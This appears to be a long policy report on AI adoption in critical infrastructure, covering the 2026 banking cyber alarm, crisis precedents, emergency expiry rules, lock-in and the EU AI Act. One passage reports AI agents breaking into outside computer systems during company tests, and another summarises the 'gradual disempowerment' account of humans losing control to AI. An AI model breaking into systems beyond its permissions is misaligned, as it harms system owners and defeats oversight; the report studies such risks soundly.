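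The ESRB also warned that urgent patches could themselves cause disruption. A bank normally tests a patch before installing it, to check that it won't interrupt a service. If too many urgent patches arrive together, the bank may have to choose between leaving a flaw open and installing a patch it hasn't fully tested. The second choice risks an outage like the one a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in 2024.

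The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) came to similar conclusions and told firms to plan for a lasting need to patch faster. It also said they should consider automated and AI-enabled defences so they could respond as quickly as AI-driven attacks unfold.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, went further by asking for written plans. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, told the banks' chief executives in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) to submit an action plan by 31 October. The Star's *ECB presses banks on AI defence plans* (2026) puts the number of banks at 110. Most of them could not have copied the American response, because euro-area banks had no access to Mythos at the time, as Canepa reported for Reuters.

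### More AI, or only faster patching?

The clearest change was faster patching, which Buch's letter listed among the immediate priorities, along with better monitoring and checks on suppliers. Buch allowed banks to use AI tools to find vulnerabilities only if they first assessed the benefits and risks thoroughly and kept the tools under human oversight. She also asked for stronger AI-enabled defences, on similar conditions. The ECB was encouraging banks to use more AI for cyber defence without relaxing its controls on how they used it.

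Some banks did deploy more AI. The large American banks began using Mythos to search their own code, and one of Reuters' sources called this kind of rapid testing the "new normal", which the bank expected to continue. By autumn, the European Banking Authority said banks in Europe were also using advanced models to find weaknesses, according to UA.News' *European Banking Authority warns of cyber risks and AI*, which gives no figures. Finding flaws is mostly monitoring and advice, as long as people decide which patches to install. It becomes closed-loop control if a bank lets the software install patches or disconnect systems by itself, which the Bank of England's advice about speed could encourage.

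There is no comparable sign that the alarm led banks to give AI control of their core business. In July the Bank of England reported that trading firms used more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. The Cambridge survey of AI in finance ended in January, so it can't show whether this changed after April.

The habit of constant AI testing, and the dependence on a few suppliers that comes with it, may outlast the crisis. Smaller banks may not be able to afford this testing. Mythos cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of Anthropic's best widely available model at the time. The ESRB warned that unequal access could let attackers reach the rest of the financial system through its weakest institutions.

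It is still uncertain whether faster patching has made banks safer. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) acknowledges that little data existed on how these models perform in the real world. In November the ECB said that malicious acts had caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks since the start of 2025, and that about a fifth of incidents had begun with outside suppliers (CNA, *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks*, 2026). An attack could still come later, but these figures are a reason for banks not to weaken the testing that prevents ordinary outages.

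Many banks also had old problems to fix. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. Buch had asked banks in July to deal with the findings of earlier inspections without delay. The alarm gave supervisors a chance to press for repairs they already wanted, much as Kingdon would expect.

### Crises that stopped a technology

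Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond to this kind of failure but let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix.

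An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after new evidence showed similarities between the two flights. The American grounding lasted 20 months, and regulators used it to reshape the automation. The aircraft returned to service with a version of MCAS that compared the readings of two sensors, could act only once each time they showed a high angle, and could no longer overpower the pilot. Airlines also had to train pilots in a simulator.

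In the second case, regulators stopped one company and let its competitor continue. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. The department said the vehicles weren't safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

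Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the United States, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024. Its competitor Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept running driverless taxis in San Francisco through the crisis, and in March 2024 California allowed it to expand its paid service to Los Angeles and more of the Bay Area.

### What decides the direction?

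These cases fit the idea that people speed up what they believe at the time is a remedy and stop what they believe is a cause. MCAS contributed to both 737 MAX crashes, but the FAA treated the first crash as a problem that pilots could manage. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash made that view hard to defend. With Cruise, officials blamed one company's vehicles and conduct, so the suspension didn't extend to Waymo.

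Having a plan ready also matters. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany closed eight reactors and decided within months to close the rest by the end of 2022. In 2002 it had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and it had postponed the closures only in 2010, so the government could return to a familiar policy.

| Crisis | How decision-makers saw the technology | What was ready | Result |
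|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic food shopping in Britain | Remedy | Retailers' websites and delivery services | Fast growth, then a partial retreat |
| Banking cyber alarm, 2026 | Both | Project Glasswing and existing cyber rules | Faster patching, more AI for finding flaws |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Cause | Power to ground aircraft | A 20-month halt, then return with weaker automation |
| Cruise, 2023 | Cause, at one company | Power to suspend permits | Cruise stopped and Waymo continued |
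| Fukushima and German reactors, 2011 | Cause | An earlier phase-out law | Closure |

The explanation is weaker at predicting what will happen. People can easily call a technology a "cause" once a regulator has stopped it, and these are famous cases, not a random sample. A technology can also be both cause and remedy, as AI was in the banking alarm, and nobody could have predicted from that in April whether banks would end up using more of it. Similarly, exchanges responded to the flash crash of 2010 by adding safeguards and kept automated trading.

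Legal power explains part of the difference. The FAA could ground every 737 MAX in the United States, and California could suspend a permit. If a food distributor's AI ordering system caused shortages, there might be no permit to suspend, even if everyone agreed on the cause. The same crisis could then speed up adoption at one operator and slow it at another, depending on what each manager thought had gone wrong.

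Even with a plan ready, a company has less influence over when its product returns to service if an authority can require evidence first. Boeing began changing MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, soon after the Lion Air crash. But once regulators had grounded the aircraft, they could insist on their own review, and the return took far longer than Boeing had hoped.

### Emergency rules that end

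Regulators and operators can make emergency deployments less likely to become permanent by deciding how each one will end before it begins. Suppose a grid company normally uses its AI dispatcher only as an adviser, but needs it to act without approval during a heatwave. The regulator could allow this for 30 days and require the company to record every rule it waives, the reason, who approved it and what the system did. The system's extra permissions would expire automatically on the last day. Before any renewal, the company would have to pass a test in which its staff run the grid for a set period without those permissions.

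An expiry date means a system is removed unless its supporters win a decision to keep it, so opponents no longer have to win a decision to remove it. In 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Germany allowed its last three reactors to run beyond the end of the year, but only until 15 April 2023. They closed on that day. The date probably held because the operators had long prepared for closure and part of the governing coalition strongly opposed any further delay.

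Expiry dates often fail to end emergency measures when renewal is easy. After the attacks of September 11, Congress set an expiry date of 31 December 2005 for sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 had more checks, including a two-year limit, a parliamentary vote every six months and a report from ministers every two months. Most of its temporary powers had ended by March 2022. Parliament then passed another law making the wider use of video links in courts permanent. That may have been sensible, but it shows how a useful emergency technology can outlast the law that introduced it.

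Logs of how an emergency waiver is used help officials decide whether to renew it. In March 2020, the US trucking regulator suspended its limits on driving hours for drivers carrying loads such as food and medical supplies. The waiver was meant to last a month, but the agency kept renewing it. From September 2021 it required companies using the waiver to report monthly on their use, and in October 2022 it let the waiver lapse. The easing of the pandemic probably contributed to that decision as much as the reports did. Still, a regulator that knows how many companies use a waiver can tell whether ending it would disrupt deliveries.

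The two responses to the banking alarm differ in the same way. Buch moved the deadline for the banks' annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, so everyone knew when the relief would end. The American pause in examinations was revealed by unnamed sources and had no public end date.

Return tests have less of a track record than expiry dates or logs. The closest precedent comes from medicine. In March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without prior review. Many proved unreliable, and in May the agency required the makers to submit evidence within ten working days or risk having their tests removed from the market. Later, makers of devices with emergency authorisation had to apply for ordinary approval to keep selling them after the emergency. These rules checked whether a product should stay in use, but a return test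 would also check whether the operator could manage without it.

A company might fail the test because its experienced dispatchers had left. Switching off the AI at once could then cause the blackout the rule was meant to prevent. The regulator could grant a short extension on condition that the company rehires or retrains staff, gives the AI no new authority in the meantime, and retakes the test on a set date.

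## Is it too late to control the rollout?

It is probably too late to remove AI from some essential services. Banks, for example, could hardly go back to checking millions of card payments for fraud without predictive models. It isn't too late to decide whether AI may run a power grid or make payments by itself, since few operators seem to allow this yet. Some people argue that even these decisions are getting beyond anyone's control. They point to the difficulty of removing a technology that other systems depend on, competition, the number of separate decisions involved, slow regulation, and a gradual loss of human influence.

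### When the window closes

Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* observes that nearly every influential American who discusses AI describes it as out of control in some way, whereas most scholars think that societies shape their technologies. We need a test to determine whether control has been lost in a particular case.

The window for control has closed when reversing or redirecting adoption would cost more than any actor able to do it would pay. If *R* is the cost and *W* is the most that any such actor would pay, the window is open as long as:

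*R* ≤ *W*

Suppose a port has let an AI system schedule its cranes for several years. Removing the system would cost $40 million in new staff, different software and delayed ships, and the port would pay at most $10 million, so it is too late for the port to remove it alone. But a government that feared a fault in all its ports at once might pay $60 million, in which case it is not too late. Changing how the system is used can also be much cheaper than removing it. If it costs $5 million to have a planner approve each schedule, the port would pay for that itself.

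*W* can rise suddenly after an accident, as it did after the second 737 MAX crash. A window that looks closed may therefore reopen, but only after people have been hurt.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his view that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now that the pollution is easy to measure, cars are hard to change. Collingridge wrote that by the time the need for change is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant,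 or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

In the test, *R* is low at first, but so is *W*, because nobody pays to prevent a harm they don't expect. The harm later raises *W*, but *R* may have risen further by then.

Collingridge thought better prediction would not solve this. He advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, so that people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it at little expense. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that someone who can't predict the harm can't tell how much flexibility to buy. He also doubts that people are ever so completely ignorant of a technology's effects. In 1990, people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of petrol cars.

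AI in infrastructure resembles the electric car in this respect. Engineers have decades of experience with control failures, bad updates and suppliers that go bankrupt. A water company can know that it must keep the pumps running when a model fails without foreseeing everything AI will do to society. The dilemma is harder to escape for dangers, such as banks all selling at once, that appear only when most operators use similar models.

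### Other things come to depend on it

Switching off an AI system may take only a minute, but other people's decisions may have come to rely on it. If better forecasts let a grid operator keep fewer power stations in reserve, the owners of the spare stations may close them. The operator then can't give up the forecasts without paying for new reserves. Staff also leave, and suppliers build their own products around the system. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others among the causes of such lock-in, and adds that small or accidental events can decide which technology gets locked in. Pendleton and colleagues expect the same in American infrastructure, writing that people will have fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course as AI displaces workers.

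This is the best of the arguments, because it describes something that has happened many times. But entrenchment comes in degrees, and preparation can make it easier to undo. Jedlička's example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. In 1886, after months of preparation, railways across the American South moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days so their trains could run on the northern network.

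A service can also depend on AI without depending on one supplier. A grid operator may never again be able to work without good AI forecasts, but it can still change who provides them and which actions they are allowed to trigger.

### Nobody can afford to hold back

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition will push people out of decisions. As AI gets better at choosing investments and managing supply chains, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. A country that gives up some of AI's benefits to keep people in charge may find that the most powerful economies made the opposite choice. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, since companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs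 them.

Because of competition, a company won't slow its AI deployment on its own, but a regulator can bind all the competitors at once. Competitive pressure is also weaker on a local power network than on ports and exchanges, which can lose business to rivals abroad.

Whether companies comply also depends on how much they have to give up. If human approval slows a freight terminal by 1%, its owner has little reason to cheat, but if it slows the terminal by 20%, inspectors will have to check constantly. Regulators can keep the loss small by requiring approval only for actions that could do serious damage.

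### Thousands of separate decisions

There may be no single rollout to control. Thousands of food companies, hauliers and utilities decide for themselves whether to use AI, and some get it without choosing to when a vendor adds it in an update. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose influence without anyone planning it, because individuals and institutions follow their own incentives. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control harder. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues pointed out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that a developer can't take back such a model after publishing it.

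A model on a server can't open a valve until somebody gives it a connection and an account. A regulator can set conditions on that connection without controlling the model. In electricity transmission, authorities already know every company that could make such a connection. Food and road haulage are harder to oversee because they include many small firms, few of which need a permit for their software.

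Open-weight models can even make reversal easier, because an operator with its own copy can keep running it if the supplier goes out of business or changes the product. InfoCom's *Κλαδικοί φορείς ζητούν αξιολόγηση κινδύνου πριν από αποκλεισμούς προμηθευτών* (2026) reports on a joint letter from European trade associations, including those for telecoms, cloud services and electricity distribution. The associations warned that an EU decision to exclude open models because of their country of origin could leave Europe dependent on a few proprietary models from outside the EU. They have a commercial interest in keeping their choice of suppliers, but their point applies to any operator that wants to be able to leave a contract.

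A more serious weakness is that authorities often don't know where AI is in use, so they can't limit or remove it.

### Rules are slower than technology

Lawyers and policy researchers call this the "pacing problem". In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Lan Xue of Tsinghua University says it is probably the greatest challenge for effective AI governance. Chris Meserole, who directs an industry body for leading AI developers, gives the example of an international standard on managing AI risks, which he says took far too long to write. It took four to five years, and ChatGPT is only about four years old.

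Europe's effort to restrict risky telecom suppliers shows how long binding rules can take. The EU recommended voluntary restrictions in 2020, but according to TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on 'high-risk suppliers'*, member states applied them unevenly. The European Commission proposed mandatory rules in January 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *EU's plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China's Huawei* (2026) reports that mobile operators would have 36 months to comply once the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers. Even if the EU published the list early in 2027, the deadline would fall in 2030, ten years after the first recommendations.

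A rule doesn't have to change with every new model, however. "No software may disconnect a hospital from the grid without a person's approval" applies equally to a model from 2023 and one from 2030. Rules also have to keep up with adoption rather than invention, and adoption is slow where equipment stays in use for years. Slow rulemaking is a bigger problem with AI agents in offices and finance, because a company can give an agent new powers in an afternoon.

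### A gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues look beyond competition and propose a broader theory called gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to take some account of what they want. If AI does the work, that need disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

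The losses would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws would help them replace more workers. This could happen even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed anyone. In the worst case, people would be unable to secure even food and shelter, and humanity could die out.

People who work in essential services have some of this influence. Dockers can strike, and control-room staff can refuse an order to cut off a rebellious city. If AI ran both the port and the grid, their owners would not need anyone's cooperation. A regulator who approved each system separately might find each one safe and never notice that together they had removed the workers' influence.

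Jedlička replies that the theory includes only feedback that makes matters worse, but people also notice what is happening to them and organise. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to resist than earlier workers were. He also expects different outcomes in the United States, the EU and China because their institutions differ.

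Jedlička's own example of the Luddites is less reassuring. They broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, but the factories kept the machines. He also imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of workers and companies whose income depends on AI and who defend its expansion. Resistance makes the future less predictable, but it doesn't guarantee that people stay in control.

Kulveit and colleagues believe that intervention is still possible, though they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They suggest measuring, for example, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Their theory is a reason to track how many people an essential service still needs, but it doesn't identify a point at which control over that service ends.

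### Removing Huawei from telecom networks

The removal of Chinese equipment from mobile networks is a well-documented late reversal in critical infrastructure. Huawei and ZTE had sold equipment to operators around the world before several governments decided that it posed a risk of spying or sabotage.

Britain decided in July 2020 that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and remove what they had by 2027. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* reports that ministers expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay the country's 5G network by up to two years. BT, a large British operator, estimated its own costs at about £500 million. Data Center Dynamics' *BT edges closer to Huawei removal from core network* reports that BT missed an end-of-2023 deadline to remove Huawei equipment from the core of its network, although it had removed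 99% of it. By March 2026 BT had also removed Huawei equipment from its 5G radio network, and its technology chief told The Mainstream (2026) that the company had in effect built that network twice.

In the United States, Congress set up a programme to reimburse operators, most of them small, but first provided only $1.9 billion of the $4.98 billion they needed. The telecom regulator's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (FCC, 2026) lists shortages of money, workers and equipment among the main causes of delay. In late 2024 Congress let the regulator borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. Operators had completed 13 of 126 projects by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026, according to *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Most of the rest missed the May deadline, and *FCC Grants Four More Rip and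 Replace Extensions* (Neenan, 2026) reports 30 extensions by 10 June.

It was too late for many of these small companies to act on their own because they could not pay for the work, but Congress could still act. The FCC has since repaid the Treasury loan, partly with money from an auction of radio frequencies, as RBR's *FCC Repays Big Treasury Loan Following Auction Success* reports.

It is less clear that anyone in the EU will pay to replace risky network equipment. Telecompaper's *EU operators estimate cost of replacing risky network vendors* gives a central estimate of €35 billion, from a study that seven operators commissioned. Huang (2026), in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*, notes that the study's upper figure is about three times what the Commission suggested. The operators want to avoid the expense, so their estimate may be too high. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa chce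 wyrzucić chiński sprzęt. Rachunek sięgnie 40 mld euro*, the study also predicts that mobile network equipment would cost 24% more with fewer suppliers.

European governments have since retreated. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that they asked for a more flexible deadline than 36 months. By early December they had also dropped a plan to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, reportedly for fear of retaliation, but kept the power to act against individual suppliers (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). In the test's terms, *W* fell as governments learned more about *R*.

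Replacing an AI model that a supplier hosts could be much easier than sending crews to replace equipment on thousands of masts. But telecom operators could buy equipment that did the same job from Ericsson and Nokia, so nobody had to run a phone network by hand. Users of AI may lack such a substitute. A food distributor that wanted to take ordering back from AI, for example, might have to rebuild skills that it couldn't buy from a supplier.

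### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The EU's restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops show that governments can hold back a food technology for decades if they act before farmers depend on it. The EU approved an insect-resistant maize called MON 810 in 1998, then stopped approving new GM crops later that year. Approvals resumed in 2004, but mostly for imports. In 2015 the EU let each member state ban cultivation, and more than half did. MON 810 is still the only GM crop that European farmers grow commercially, mainly in Spain.

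The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the EU's halt to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. American officials claimed that the halt cost their maize growers about $300 million a year in lost exports. Research also suffered. Lheureux and colleagues (2003), in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that applications for field trials fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

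The EU never kept GM products out altogether. Its livestock farmers rely on imported soy, most of which is genetically modified, and governments have continued to allow those imports. The EU could still control which GM crops were grown in its fields, but it had largely lost the chance to keep them out of animal feed. Even the rules on cultivation have begun to loosen. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules.

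European governments had advantages in controlling GM crops that they mostly lack with AI. Planting GM seed legally required prior approval, and laboratories could test fields for it. European shoppers also saw little benefit in the early crops, which mainly helped farmers, so politicians lost few votes by refusing them. AI software is harder to detect, and in many services an operator can install it without asking anyone. The GM case is good evidence that governments can sometimes resist economic pressure, but weaker evidence that regulators could hold back software.

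### The pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies reported temporary slowdowns in 2026, despite the claim that nobody in a race can slow down. In July, employees of AI companies called for slower development in a letter. In August, after their own agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had paused some of their training. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic's lasted several.

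On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Later that month OpenAI paused more of its work on its most capable models and shelved one it had planned to release in October.

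These decisions contradict the strongest version of the race argument, that no leading developer can risk stopping even briefly. But the August pauses lasted only weeks and followed embarrassing incidents, so they don't show that a company would accept falling a year behind its competitors.

We also learn little from them about deployment. A power company could keep installing models already on sale. Gan (2026) shows in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* why slower development need not mean slower adoption. He describes the proposals for pacing as ways of dividing an AI company's computing power among research on stronger models, research on safety, and service to customers. If safety research gets its extra computing power from research on stronger models, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. A proposal from the AI Futures Project would guarantee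 customers a minimum share.

Slower development would still help operators by giving them fewer new versions to assess and more time to learn how the existing ones fail. But it could also speed up some deployments, because managers who expect a much better model next year have a reason to wait, and they would lose that reason if progress slowed.

The number of decision-makers also matters. A few companies build the most advanced models, and their chief executives can respond to one another within days, but no comparable group could speak for thousands of utilities, banks and food distributors.

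Pendleton and colleagues published their study on 3 December, after these calls and pauses. They mention the AI companies' calls for slower development, but still find that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than the risks can be managed. They think remedies are possible now, but that "the window of time is limited" and fixing problems later will become prohibitively costly. They add that the present boom gives companies enough reason to pay for safeguards. This is plausible, since a manual fallback adds little to the budget of a project still under construction.

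### Which uses are still open?

No survey measures what operators would lose by giving up AI, so any classification of AI uses has to rely on how long each use has existed, how much authority the AI has and what could replace it.

| Use of AI | Is it too late to go back? | What operators and regulators can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting electricity demand, scoring payments for fraud | Probably yes | The supplier, and what a forecast or score may trigger |
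| Searching software for security flaws | Soon, because attackers use AI too | Whether AI may install patches or disconnect systems |
| Ordering food, scheduling freight | Unclear, and it probably varies by company | Whether planners keep practising, and the terms for leaving a supplier |
| Advising control rooms, predicting maintenance | No, as long as staff can still do the work | Almost everything |
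| Chatbots in offices | No, since staff can usually switch to another tool | Almost everything |
| AI agents that trade or make payments, closed-loop control of a grid | No, since few operators seem to have started | Whether to allow it at all |

The evidence for the last row is strongest in finance, where few of the British firms surveyed let agents trade or make payments. For power grids, the row relies on older and thinner reports and excludes fixed-rule automation.

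Authorities could watch for signs that a window is closing:

- An operator fails its drills without the AI system, or stops holding them.
- A company builds a new control room or warehouse with no way to run it manually.
- Planners cut reserves of electricity, cash or food because they trust an AI forecast.
- Only one supplier bids when a contract comes up for renewal, or replacing the system would take longer than the service could manage without it.
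- Regulators keep extending a deadline because enforcing it would interrupt the service.

The last sign can have more than one cause. American telecom operators received extensions partly because they were short of money and workers, and many finished once the money arrived. The trade associations that wrote to the EU argued instead that some critical dependencies are hard to replace in the short or medium term because removing them could interrupt services. They also asked the EU to restrict suppliers by identity only where the supplier can still access, update or influence a component after installation. An AI model that a grid company rents over the internet would meet that condition.

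An operator could track how dependent it is on an AI system by asking its engineers each year how long it would take, and what it would cost, to run the service without it. If the time estimate for an AI dispatcher rises from two weeks to eighteen months, the operator should find out why before giving the system more authority.

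## Which laws and regulators can delay or refuse a deployment?

Few laws let an outside authority refuse an AI system before an operator deploys it. American nuclear plants face the strictest check, because they need approval for any change that could cause a new kind of accident. Bank supervisors can intervene at any time but seldom approve software in advance. The EU's AI Act will impose duties on some AI used in electricity, gas, water and road traffic from December 2027, but vendors will assess their own systems. Software that orders food or schedules freight usually needs no regulator's approval.

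How much a legal power slows deployment depends on who can refuse, when, on what evidence, and how long they take to decide. Suppose a grid company plans to let its AI dispatcher control power stations from 1 March without human approval. If the law requires a regulator's consent, the company must wait for the regulator's decision. If the regulator can only order changes afterwards, the system starts on 1 March. The regulator may not hear about it until something goes wrong, and by then the company may have laid off its human dispatchers.

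### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places heavier duties on those it classes as high-risk. Under point 2 of Annex III, high-risk uses include "safety components" in the running of critical digital infrastructure (services such as data centres and cloud computing) and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure itself, or people and property.

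The European Commission's draft guidelines define high-risk infrastructure systems narrowly. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives three conditions: the vendor must intend the system as a safety component, the system must help run one of the listed services, and the operator must be a designated critical entity under the EU's resilience directive. If two water companies install the same system and the government has designated only the larger one, the smaller company's system is not high-risk. This is reasonable for a single failure, since a failure at a small company affects fewer people. But if fifty small companies share a model, one bad update could affect as many people as a failure at a large company.

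The EU changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. A system that only improves performance or efficiency, or only automates a task, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The vendor decides the system's intended purpose.

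A vendor could therefore describe an AI dispatcher as a way to save fuel. If the dispatcher only advises, it would probably fall outside the high-risk category. If it runs power stations in closed-loop control, a failure could cut off power to hospitals, so the exception for dangerous failures should make it high-risk. But the vendor makes the first judgement, and would save money by deciding that the dispatcher is not high-risk.

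The Commission's draft examples on its AI Act Service Desk website show how hard it is to decide which systems are high-risk. A system that adjusts traffic lights and an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network both count as high-risk. A system that forecasts electricity demand does not, as long as other equipment handles the core safety functions. Neither does one that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, because it only adds to the operators' options.

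In its draft electricity examples, the Commission classifies a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as distributing load, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. The Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm, though it accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June, before the new definition became law, so the final examples may differ.

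Most of the excluded systems give information or advice, and most of the included ones either act or guard against immediate danger. Whether a system is included therefore depends roughly on its authority. The category largely fails to account for what happens when operators stop questioning advice that has been right for years.

### Vendors assess themselves

A vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also keep logs and be accurate, robust and secure. The operator must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act,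 sets out the operator's duties in full.

Before selling the system, the vendor has to establish that it meets the requirements. For infrastructure, the vendor does this through its own internal checks, and nobody else has to agree before the system goes live. The act also exempts infrastructure systems from the fundamental rights assessment that public bodies, and private companies providing public services, must carry out for most other high-risk uses.

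The Commission can require outside assessment for these systems without a new act of Parliament. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors. If it used this power, the AI Act would let a third party refuse an AI system in infrastructure.

Once a system is on the market, national authorities can investigate it and order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Companies that break the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for large companies the limit is whichever is higher. Authorities can use these powers only against systems they know about.

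The act also lets a national authority allow a system into service before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include protecting "key industrial and infrastructural assets". The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, and other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object. The permission lasts only while the vendor completes the assessment. However, the assessment will not show whether the operator could still manage without the system.

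### A deadline that rewards an early start

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments delayed them by "16 months" (*Digital Omnibus on AI*), to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

The act's exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system that is on the market before the deadline falls under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified in 2026 that this rule covers every unit of the same type and model, including those sold after the deadline. If a vendor sells an AI pressure controller to one water company in November 2027, it can still sell the same design to others in 2029 without any assessment, while a competitor that makes its first sale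 in January 2028 has to meet every requirement.

The AI Act leaves vendors free of its requirements until a set date, and products brought to market before then stay exempt. This gives vendors a reason to release products before they are ready and to leave old designs alone, since a major improvement would end the exemption even if it made the product safer. Acemoglu and Lensman's temporary bar would instead restrict dangerous uses before the date.

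The reward may be smaller in practice because AI products change often. Its size depends largely on whether authorities treat retraining a model as a significant change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must also comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age, though a private grid company's system has no such deadline.

### How nuclear plants control change

American nuclear plants have worked for decades under a rule that paces change without mentioning AI. Each plant has a safety analysis report, in which the owner explains how its equipment and staff would prevent or handle accidents. The rule is section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out. It lets the owner alter the plant or its procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), provided that the change doesn't affect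 the technical specifications in the licence and meets none of eight criteria. The owner needs the NRC's approval first if the change would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of a known type of accident, or in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions (two criteria);
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction (two criteria);
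- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation that the safety case relies on.

Under the rule, the scrutiny an AI system receives depends on its use. A language model that summarises old maintenance records would rarely affect anything in the safety report, so the owner could install it freely. A model that advises operators during a fault needs closer review, because the plant's procedures include assumptions about what operators do and how fast. Those assumptions may no longer hold if operators wait for the model's advice. A model that controls the cooling pumps could fail in ways the report does not cover, so installing it would almost certainly require approval.

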